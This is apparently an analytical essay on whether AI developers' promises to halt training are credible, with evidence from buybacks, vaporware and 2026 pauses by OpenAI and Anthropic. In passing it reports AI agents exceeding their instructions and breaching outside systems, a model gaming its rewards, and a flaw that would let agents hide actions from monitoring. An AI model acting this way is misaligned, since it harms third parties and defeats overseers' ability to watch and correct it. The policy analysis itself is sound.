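Share repurchases provide a long record of non-binding plans that several audiences hear. In an open-market repurchase program, a company announces that it may buy back a certain number of its own shares at market prices, but it doesn't have to buy any.

Most companies that announce a share repurchase buy a large part of what they announce. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) covers 450 US programs from 1981 to 1990. On average, the companies bought 74 to 82% of the shares they had announced within three years. They bought more after their share price had fallen and when they had more cash coming in.

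Researchers had to estimate these purchases because US companies didn't have to report them until the rules changed in 2003. Alice Bonaimé found that companies announced fewer and smaller programs after the change, according to *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases* (Yamaguchi, 2021). Before the change, companies may therefore have announced some programs that they never expected to carry out in full.

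Companies also differed widely from the average. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani (2025), in *Essays in Finance*, found in company filings for 2004 to 2019 that some companies bought nothing while others finished quickly.

Share prices nevertheless rise when companies announce a program. Manconi, Peyer and Vermaelen (2014) report that earlier US research found an average rise of about 3%, followed by abnormal returns (returns beyond those expected given the market's performance) of around 30% over three to four years. Other estimates of the long-run gain are lower, including an average of 12.1% over four years in a 1995 study by David Ikenberry and colleagues.

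Bargeron, Bonaime and Thomas (2017), in *The Timing and Source of Long-Run Returns Following Repurchases*, found that abnormal returns were indistinguishable from zero between the announcement of a repurchase program and the announcement that it was complete. The later gains came mostly in jumps, when the company announced another program or somebody tried to take it over, rather than gradually as investors realized that the original announcement was true.

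Economists disagree about what investors learn from the first announcement of a share repurchase. One theory is that managers are signaling that they think the shares are undervalued, and another is that they are promising not to waste spare cash on bad projects. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani reviews mixed evidence on both. One study found that companies' operating performance didn't improve after announcements, while another found that it did, especially among companies that went on to buy shares. In a survey, 86% of chief financial officers gave undervaluation as a main reason for repurchases, but they would have had reason to say so even if it weren't true.

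Better evidence comes from a 2003 scandal over trading by US mutual funds. Investors pulled money out of the funds involved, and the shares those funds held fell in price for reasons unrelated to the companies' businesses. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani found that the affected companies became more likely to repurchase shares and bought more of them. Low prices seem to cause buybacks, but this doesn't explain why a company would announce one and then buy nothing.

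Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2015), in *The Share Repurchase Announcement Puzzle*, propose that a share repurchase announcement draws the attention of a second audience, speculators, who investigate the company. Suppose its shares trade at 100. If they are worth 120, speculators buy them and the price rises without the company spending anything. If they are worth only 85, the investigation pushes the price down. An overvalued company therefore has a reason not to make the announcement, even though it is free.

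The theory predicts that very undervalued companies can rely on speculators, while slightly undervalued ones attract little attention and have to buy the shares themselves. The data fit this prediction. SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) reports that prices and trading volume rose more around announcements by companies that then bought nothing than around those by companies that followed through. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani found that companies that completed little of their programs beat analysts' forecasts in the first two years, while those that completed most of them did so in the third and fourth. Managers who expect the market to correct itself soon may see no need to buy.

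A company that doesn't follow through hasn't necessarily misled anybody, though some may have. Kumar, Langberg and Oded (2024) point out that insiders can sell their shares when an announcement raises the price. This gives overvalued companies a reason to imitate undervalued ones, especially if insiders can sell before speculators have finished investigating.

A promise to halt might similarly attract scrutiny, so an opportunist might avoid making one. But speculators can investigate what a company is worth today, while outsiders can inspect only the preparations for a future halt.

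Reputation also seems to work better for buybacks than it did for climate targets. Bonaimé (2012), in *Repurchases, reputation, and returns*, found that companies that had completed more of their past programs also completed more of their current ones, and that their share prices rose more when they announced the current programs. Companies with poor records were more likely to use accelerated repurchases, which are more binding. Investors have money at stake and see many announcements of similar size from the same company, so they have good reason to keep track of its record.

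### Software that arrives late or never

Technology companies often announce products long before they can sell them. People in the industry call a product vaporware if it arrives very late or never. An early announcement can persuade customers to wait instead of buying from a competitor and persuade competitors not to develop something similar, even if the product doesn't arrive on time.

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao built a game-theoretic model in which some companies announce products too early in order to discourage competitors from developing rival ones. They then compared the announced and actual release dates of software products, and found a pattern consistent with some companies announcing early on purpose.

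A delay by itself is weak evidence that a company meant to mislead, because software is hard to schedule. If one announcement in ten is deliberately misleading, and 95% of products announced that way arrive late compared with 60% of those announced sincerely, a delay raises the chance that the announcement was misleading only from 10% to 15%. Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 and released it two years later, which fits either a bluff or an optimistic schedule.

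Internal documents can reveal more. In 1995 a US judge, Stanley Sporkin, refused to approve an antitrust settlement with Microsoft, partly because it didn't deal with vaporware. He cited documents in which Microsoft employees described announcing products early to reduce a competitor's head start. An appeals court overturned his decision. Even these documents show only that Microsoft wanted its announcements to affect a competitor, and a company with a realistic release date might want that too.

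A company may avoid announcing a product early because customers might stop buying its current one while they wait. A market leader stands to lose more sales this way than a newcomer with nothing to sell yet. Jehoshua Eliashberg and Thomas Robertson found in *New Product Preannouncing Behavior* (1988) that companies with less dominant market positions were more likely to announce products early. Fear of antitrust lawsuits may also have kept the leaders quiet. If leaders stay quiet to protect current sales, an early announcement from a leader is more believable than one from a newcomer, because the leader gives up sales by making it.

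### From routine plans to a rare one

These records show that nonbinding announcements can still be informative, and that companies often do much of what they announce. They don't provide a base rate for halts, so it would be a mistake to start from the 74 to 82% figure for repurchases and adjust it a little.

The main problem is that companies can choose when to carry out a buyback. They buy more when their shares are cheap and they have plenty of cash, and they can wait up to three years to do so. A developer would have to halt when the trigger occurred, even if its newest model was just pulling ahead of its rivals'.

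An average completion rate may not show how companies behave when following through is expensive. Suppose that three-quarters of repurchase programs are cheap to carry out, and that companies buy 95% of the announced shares in those programs but only 25% in the rest. The overall average would still be about 78%. A halt is also expensive to carry out, so a more useful study would take companies that ran short of cash after announcing a buyback and compare those that had described it as a firm plan with those that had said only that they might buy.

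Late software is also an imperfect comparison because a product can be late even when everyone at the company is trying to finish it. Stopping a training run is technically easy, so a developer that failed to halt after its trigger occurred would have much less room to blame bad luck. It could still argue that the trigger hadn't occurred, whereas a software company can't deny that its release date has passed.

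## What AI developers said about halting and what they did

A few real halts now make it possible to check how well AI developers' written promises predicted what they did when something went wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its training. Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later, and OpenAI stopped again in late September. These halts were much shorter or narrower than the six-month halt in the running example, so they can't show whether a developer would go through with one of that size.

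### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards it would need at each. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it fell behind on the necessary safety procedures. In its notes on the October 2024 revision, Anthropic stated the promise more firmly, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

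Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a given level and which safeguards were adequate. Anthropic (2026) recounts that some models came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it, and that it added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, meant mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. An opportunistic company could have used the doubt as an excuse to do nothing, so this counts in Anthropic's favor. But Anthropic also describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, so the promise was fairly easy to keep.

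In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers at that level didn't call for protection against such insiders. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a standard or lowering one it was about to miss.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise. It still listed the safeguards it thought the whole industry should adopt, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest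 requirements alone. Here Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Time inconsistency would predict this sequence. The promise constrained Anthropic little while the most dangerous capabilities were years away, and Anthropic withdrew it as they came closer. But an earnest developer might do the same if it had Aumann's payoffs and had concluded that its rivals would keep racing. Anthropic itself argued that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. The revision is therefore weak evidence about which type Anthropic is. Its effect on future decisions is clearer, because Anthropic can now continue development in many situations without breaking its word.

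Critics treated the change as a broken promise. PC Gamer called the pause Anthropic's "defining safety promise". Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a "binary trigger", under which it would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. That overstates the old policy, which required adequate safeguards, not certainty. Semafor also quotes a board member who welcomed the new policy's flexibility and compared the old approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. The comparison supports the critics' view more than Anthropic's, since the ropes were useful only because Odysseus would later want to escape.

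Anthropic wrote that it had considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but had decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It instead openly withdrew its promise to pause, which was more honest than loosening the definitions or dropping the promise silently, the way many companies dropped their climate targets. Outsiders who read the new policy at least know not to count on a pause.

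The new policy does contain some promises to delay. Besides the one that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, Anthropic promises to delay if all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and it can't yet match them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of these situations. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, and lists new versions that took effect on April 2, April 29 and May 26, 2026.

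### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) retained a promise to halt development. It defined a "Critical" level for each of three kinds of dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

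The word "specified" is loose enough that OpenAI could satisfy it by writing the standards down, although elsewhere in the framework it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. An internal advisory group can't block that decision, but the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It can do this only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

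On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level. It was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

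Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. A significant number of projects involving Astra also stayed paused. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

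Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how strictly one reads the framework. OpenAI had drawn up stricter requirements by August 7, so it could argue that it had specified its safeguards and no longer had to halt completely. A strict reader would object that on August 18 OpenAI was still only starting to implement some of these requirements, and had kept developing a model it thought might be Critical. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had reached that level.

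OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting it. So when the trigger occurred, OpenAI was working from a document it already considered out of date.

The two-week pause was only partly predictable from the framework. OpenAI had tied its promise of a halt to a model's capabilities, but the pause was also a response to OpenAI models other than Astra breaching the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The framework would also have led an outsider to expect a full stop, but the stops were partial.

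One of the August measures is closer to a promise outsiders could test, because it has a clear trigger, a deadline and a specified response. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule probably applies far more often than the rule about Critical models. If OpenAI published how often staff received these alerts and how often they paused, outsiders would have a record of many small halts, including some at inconvenient moments.

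### Halts that outsiders heard about late

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models "for several weeks". These environments are the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practices. Most of the training had resumed by then, though some environments remained off. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which its models run. Anthropic described the pause as a response to security incidents, not as a requirement of its scaling policy.

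When OpenAI disclosed its pause on August 18, Anthropic argued, according to Axios, that its own safety measures prevented the misaligned behavior that might require such a pause. But Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it was probably under way at the time or had only just ended. Anthropic may have meant that it didn't need to stop as much as OpenAI had, but anyone who took its statement to mean that it was training as usual would have been wrong.

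Developers may therefore halt more often than the public knows. In the same post, Anthropic disclosed that it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February and had frozen all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April. It had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Companies have reasons to keep such decisions quiet, since customers and investors may take them as bad news, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that other developers never paused.

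In early September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a pause, after OpenAI, which implies that Google DeepMind had not revealed one. Google DeepMind's chief executive had suggested earlier in the year, according to Semafor, that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators' involvement. That statement is more believable than a promise to halt would be, because a developer trying to maximize trust wouldn't volunteer it. It could also be a convenient excuse, but either way outsiders should think Google DeepMind is less likely to halt alone.

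OpenAI announced its September halt as the halt began. On September 25 the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its AI agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites, and within hours it had paused training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

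OpenAI resumed training on October 1, less than a week later, but didn't disclose this until October 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, people outside the company could reasonably have believed the halt was still in force. Anyone who wants to rely on a developer's promise to halt should therefore ask whether it has also promised to say when the halt ends.

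OpenAI justified resuming training by citing its own tests, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access during training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI resumed internal use of its most advanced models. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

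The September condition for resuming required OpenAI to be confident, and only OpenAI could know whether it was. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely has the same weakness. News reports also differ on what set off OpenAI's halt. KQED connects it with the government websites, while BNN Bloomberg attributes it to an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Outsiders who don't know the trigger can't tell whether a similar event would lead OpenAI to halt again.

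### Would an opportunist have halted too?

The table compares the three halts by what each company had promised, how much it stopped and what outsiders could see.

| Halt | Earlier promise | What stopped | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Full halt at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment; largest planned run and some Astra work for longer | OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause afterward |
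| Anthropic, August | None that clearly applied | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Nothing until most training had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | None that clearly applied | Training of its latest models, for less than a week | The start at once, the end three weeks late |

Written promises predicted the companies' actions poorly. In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, but it paused some training in August anyway. OpenAI kept the word "halt" in its framework, then stopped much less than the word suggests. In all three episodes, the company had a security problem that it needed to fix, whatever its policy required.

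That need is the main rival explanation. A developer whose models have broken into other people's systems faces lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation if it happens again. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Even an opportunist would want to stop for a few days or weeks to prevent further incidents.

A developer might also pause because a training run was going badly. In reinforcement learning, poor training is hard to separate from a safety problem, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is both less safe and less useful. Anthropic discarded those three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards, but a company that cared only about quality would probably have done the same. According to Axios, Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees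 of misalignment", which could mean that they were dangerous, disappointing as products, or both.

Scarce computing power is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's August pause. A developer short of computing power could present idle weeks as caution, but it would be unlikely to add a large new use for it at the same time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that activity made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add 5% to the total. Unlike a pause that has ended, the monitoring is an installment cost, which OpenAI bears for as long as it continues the monitoring.

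The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that figure excludes the delay to training. The delay doesn't seem to have put OpenAI behind its competitors. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found it roughly level with Anthropic's best public model.

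Both companies probably had a lot to gain from being believed. Nolan reported that each was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers. Gizmodo was more skeptical and suggested that the companies could appear to champion safety without taking much initiative. OpenAI, however, presented its August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and Anthropic described pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

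Spence's condition helps us judge between these readings. Suppose that after a public breach, 90% of earnest developers and 75% of opportunists would pause some training for two weeks. The likelihood ratio is 1.2. After seeing such a pause, a regulator that started at even odds would become 55% sure the developer was earnest, and its estimate of the chance of a six-month halt would rise only from 40% to 43%.

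The hold on OpenAI's largest planned run could be stronger evidence, because an opportunist would be more reluctant to delay the run that mattered most to its competitive position. But OpenAI didn't give the run's size or planned start date when it announced the hold. If the run wasn't due to begin until October, OpenAI gave up nothing by putting it on hold in August.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability would also make halts more informative, because a company that chooses the trigger, scope and length afterward can call any convenient interruption a safety halt. If it names them beforehand, outsiders can see whether it stops even when that is inconvenient.

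### What forecasters expected

Before these halts, forecasters thought a large one was very unlikely. In March 2024, the question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024) opened on Metaculus, a forecasting site. It concerned a pause before 2026, for safety reasons, of all training runs above a certain size. The 85 people who answered gave this a 2.5% chance, with a range of 1% to 5%.

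The deadline seems to have passed without such an announcement. Fortune called the August 2026 pause OpenAI's first. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation in which one developer paused for safety while others moved ahead had "not yet arisen".

The 2.5% depends both on how likely a developer's models were to become too dangerous before the deadline and on how likely the developer was to halt if they did. If forecasters put the chance of that danger arising at 10%, their answer implies a 25% chance of a halt once it arose. If they put it at 50%, their answer implies only a 5% chance.

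The question's wording matters just as much. If 2.5% over 22 months reflected a steady rate, the chance of such an announcement in the first nine months of 2026 would have been about 1%. Two of the three companies announced a total of three pauses in those months, but it isn't clear that any of them would have counted. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic stopped environments it considered risky, not runs above a certain size. OpenAI's September halt came closest to qualifying. Forecasters could have been right that a halt of all large runs was unlikely, even though brief, partial halts were about to become fairly common.

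Metaculus also asked forecasters whether three or more leading developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. They gave that a 10% chance, four times the chance they gave a halt by any one of the three companies. The difference makes sense if a joint promise requires developers to give up less than a halt does, and if they are more willing to hold back when their rivals do too.

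### The proposal for common limits

The newest announcements are about limits that developers would agree on in advance. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit, and OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify how a developer would pass the check.

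OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested measuring progress toward such limits by a model's "loss" or "perplexity" in pretraining, the stage in which it first learns to predict text. Both measure how badly the model predicts. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to collaborate on shared measures.

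In Pachocki's plan, each company would commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough. This promise would be easier to check than "we would probably halt", because it depends on a number rather than on a company's private worries. But Kaplan argues that the number reflects only part of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

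The summer's events support the last objection. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, and both companies paused reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay below an agreed limit on loss while expanding the kind of training it had recently thought risky enough to pause.

Publishing the figures was a small sacrifice. Pachocki wrote that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real disadvantage. However, an opportunist would lose about as much by publishing as an earnest developer would, so publishing does little to help outsiders tell them apart. It may have done more to encourage a rival to publish. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, as saying that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic, and Anthropic published its own curve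 soon afterward. Both companies gave up some secrecy, but sharing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

Somebody would also need to check that companies kept to agreed limits. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could do part of this. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators would report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company divides its computing power among uses. With that information, an evaluator could see whether a company that had announced a halt had stopped training, and when it started again.

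## How to update on a developer's stated odds of halting

Suppose a developer's chief executive tells a reporter that there is a 70% chance the company would halt if its models became too dangerous. Adopting 70% as an estimate would be naive, but the statement may still be informative. To use it, an outsider can first settle what the number refers to, then estimate how likely a halt was without considering the statement, judge how often each type of developer would say such a thing, and finally allow for how the statement itself may change what happens.

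### What the number refers to

Outsiders need to know what would count as a halt, when it would have to happen, and whether the odds assume the trigger has occurred. As before, a halt means stopping all training of the most capable models for six months. It must also begin within a month of the trigger, because without a deadline, a developer could delay indefinitely without breaking its word.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. The scope of such a delay matters because a company could postpone pre-training its next model without stopping a training run already under way.

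The odds of halting also depend on the period they cover. If the years are independent, a developer with a 10% chance of halting in any one year has a 41% chance of halting at least once in five years.

The trigger probably causes the most confusion. If a developer would halt only when the trigger occurs, then

*chance of a halt = chance that the trigger occurs × chance of a halt if it does.*

A developer that gives a 10% chance of halting might think the trigger has a 12.5% chance of occurring and that it would then halt 80% of the time. Or it might think the trigger has an 80% chance of occurring and that it would then halt 12.5% of the time. The stated odds are the same, but the developer is likely to stop after the trigger occurs only in the first case. A regulator deciding whether to rely on the developer needs the chance of a halt once the trigger occurs, whereas an investor worried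 about idle months needs the overall chance of a halt. It is therefore better to ask the developer for both the chance of the trigger and the chance that it would halt if the trigger occurred.

Amodei's promise to stop gives neither the odds of the trigger nor the odds that Anthropic would then stop. The trigger is a change in what Anthropic believes, so a reader can't infer that it is likely just from agreeing with a more pessimistic outsider. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is much less optimistic than Amodei about building AI safely, and doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If there is a 3% chance that Anthropic's beliefs change in the way the promise requires, and a 90% chance that it would then stop, the chance of a halt by this route is 2.7%.

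### Working through "70 percent"

Suppose the chief executive confirms that 70% is the chance of a halt once the trigger has occurred. This example is more skeptical than the earlier ones and assumes that only a fifth of developers are earnest. An earnest developer has a 60% chance of halting once the trigger occurs. The rest are opportunists, which have a 10% chance. Before the statement, the chance of a halt once the trigger occurs is therefore 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%.

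Some outsiders would start with lower odds. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the AI industry, or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. But this distrust doesn't measure how likely developers are to halt, so the 20% is an assumption too.

Next, the outsider considers how likely each type of developer is to say "70 percent". Suppose, as in the first halting example, that 90% of earnest developers would and 60% of opportunists would. The likelihood ratio is again 1.5, so the odds that the developer is earnest rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a 27% chance. Now suppose the statement has a cost that falls mainly on opportunists, perhaps because the developer has to deposit money that it forfeits if it carries on. Only 10% of opportunists would then make the statement.

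| | Free statement | Costly statement |
|---|---|---|
| Earnest developers who would make it | 90% | 90% |
| Opportunists who would make it | 60% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Chance that the developer is earnest | 27% | 69% |
| Chance of a halt if the trigger occurs | 24% | 45% |

The free statement raises the outsider's estimate by only four percentage points, and the costly one raises it by 25. Revealing the developer's type can't raise the estimate above 60%, because even earnest developers halt only 60% of the time. To go higher, the outsider would need a reason to think earnest developers had become more likely to halt.

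The calculation doesn't use the 70% figure itself, only the share of each type of developer that would state it. If the same shares would say "95 percent", the estimate after hearing that would also be 24%. A higher number can even lower the estimate. Suppose 40% of opportunists would say 95% but only 30% of earnest developers would, because the rest dislike exaggerating that much. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, and the estimate falls from 20% to 18%.

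### Low odds, revisions and past halts

The same method works for other statements. Suppose every developer says "70 percent", says "10 percent" or declines to answer.

| Response | Earnest developers | Opportunists | Chance of a halt after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70 percent" | 90% | 60% | 24% |
| "10 percent" | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| No answer | 8% | 30% | 13% |

As with the intervals described earlier, an outsider can take low odds more literally than high ones. If a developer said "1 percent", the outsider should put the chance of halting below 10%, even though neither type in the example halts that rarely. Such a low number would suggest that the example left out a type of developer that would almost never halt.

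Low stated odds of halting are less believable when the speaker has something to gain from them. Investors worried about idle months want to hear a chief executive say "10 percent," and even an earnest developer might say it to them. If a developer were equally likely to tell investors this whether or not it was earnest, the estimate would stay at 20%.

A revision downward is informative for the same reason that low odds are. Suppose the developer that said 70% lowers its figure to 40% a year later. If 10% of earnest developers and 30% of opportunists would do this, the chance that the developer is earnest falls from 27% to 11%, and the chance of a halt falls from 24% to 16%. The new figure is still far above the outsider's estimate, but the direction of the change matters more than the level.

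The developer might have lowered its stated odds because a rival caught up, giving it more to lose by halting. That would reduce even an earnest developer's chance of halting. If that chance fell from 60% to 40%, the overall estimate would drop further, to 13%.

Outsiders should also adjust in advance for revisions they can predict. Suppose a developer puts its odds of halting at 70%, but there is an even chance that it will cut this to 40% when the trigger looks close, and otherwise it will stick to 70%. Its later statement will be 55% on average, so an honest forecaster would have said 55% at the start.

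Actions can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the trigger occurs after the developer says "70 percent", and it halts for the full six months. An earnest developer is six times as likely to do this as an opportunist. The chance that the developer is earnest rises from 27% to 69%, and the chance that it would halt again rises to 45%, the same as after the costly statement. If it carries on instead, the chance that it would halt next time falls to 17%. These estimates for next time assume that its circumstances haven't changed. A developer that has just lost six months of sales may be unable to afford another halt.

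The brief pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence, because many opportunists would have paused too. With the likelihood ratio of 1.2 used earlier for such a pause, the estimate rises only from 24% to 26%. It is also unclear whether training could have begun any sooner, both for the delay that Lotz reports and for OpenAI's hold on its largest run.

### What silence means

In the table above, silence is nearly as bad a sign as "10 percent", but only because the example assumes opportunists keep quiet more often. A well-known argument suggests silence should always be a bad sign. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman leaves out would make the product look worse.

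Suppose five developers have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of halting. Each has a document that proves its odds, which it can publish or keep private but can't forge. If nobody published, outsiders would assume the average, 50%, for everyone. The developers at 70% and 90% would do better by publishing. Outsiders would then know that a silent developer was at 10%, 30% or 50%, an average of 30%, so the developer at 50% would publish too. That would leave an average of 20%, so the developer at 30% would also publish. Only the developer at 10% would have no reason to, and outsiders could infer its odds from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

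The process depends on proof, but no document can prove what a board will decide in a future crisis. Even a sincere written plan shows only what the company intends today. Without proof, a developer with a 10% chance of halting can claim 90% as easily as one whose chance is 90%, so the process never starts.

Silence could even be a good sign, because earnest developers might refuse to give odds rather than promise something they can't guarantee. If 30% of earnest developers and 10% of opportunists declined to answer, silence would raise the estimate from 20% to 31%. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research that found somewhat similar behavior among restaurants. The highest-rated restaurants don't display their hygiene ratings, while those with fairly good ratings do, to stand out from worse ones.

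Unraveling can also stop early when developers do have proof. Suppose half of all developers have never worked out their odds, so they have no document to publish, and their average chance of halting is 50%. Developers that know they are at 10% or 30% can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Silent developers then have an average chance of 41%, and only those that know they are at 50% or above publish. Bond and Zeng add that a speaker may stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. A developer that doesn't know whether its listeners would welcome a halt may find it safest to say nothing.

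Milgrom's argument is more useful for judging a developer's preparations than its intentions. A developer can show outsiders a shutdown procedure, a contract that lets it suspend its computing orders, or the minutes of a board vote. If it has these and wants to be trusted, it should be willing to show them, perhaps to an auditor if they are confidential. When a developer promises to halt but won't show anyone its preparations, outsiders should suspect that it hasn't made any.

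People tend to be too forgiving of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could reveal information truthfully or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders rarely get such feedback about halts.

### When the statement changes the odds

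The calculations so far leave out the other way in which an announcement matters, which is by changing what regulators, rivals and employees do.

Suppose employees hear their chief executive say "70 percent" and hold the company to it. This raises an earnest developer's chance of halting from 60% to 70%, and an opportunist's from 10% to 20%. If there is a 27% chance that the developer is earnest, the chance of a halt rises from 24% to 34%. Suppose instead that the statement persuades the regulator to withdraw its inspectors, which lowers the two chances to 50% and 5%. The chance of a halt is then 17%, lower than before the developer spoke, even though the statement makes the developer look more earnest.

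Computer scientists call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. An honest forecaster making one has to find a number, called a fixed point, that will still be right after people react to it.

For example, suppose a developer's chance of halting would be 60% if everyone expected it to carry on. Each percentage point in its stated odds lowers the actual chance by half a point, because regulators relax and rivals speed up. If it says "60 percent", the chance falls to 30%. If it says "30 percent", the chance is 45%. The honest number, *s*, solves

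*s = 60 − s/2, and so s = 40.*

Only "40 percent" comes true. A developer that says "70 percent" reduces its actual chance to 25%, so the statement is partly self-defeating.

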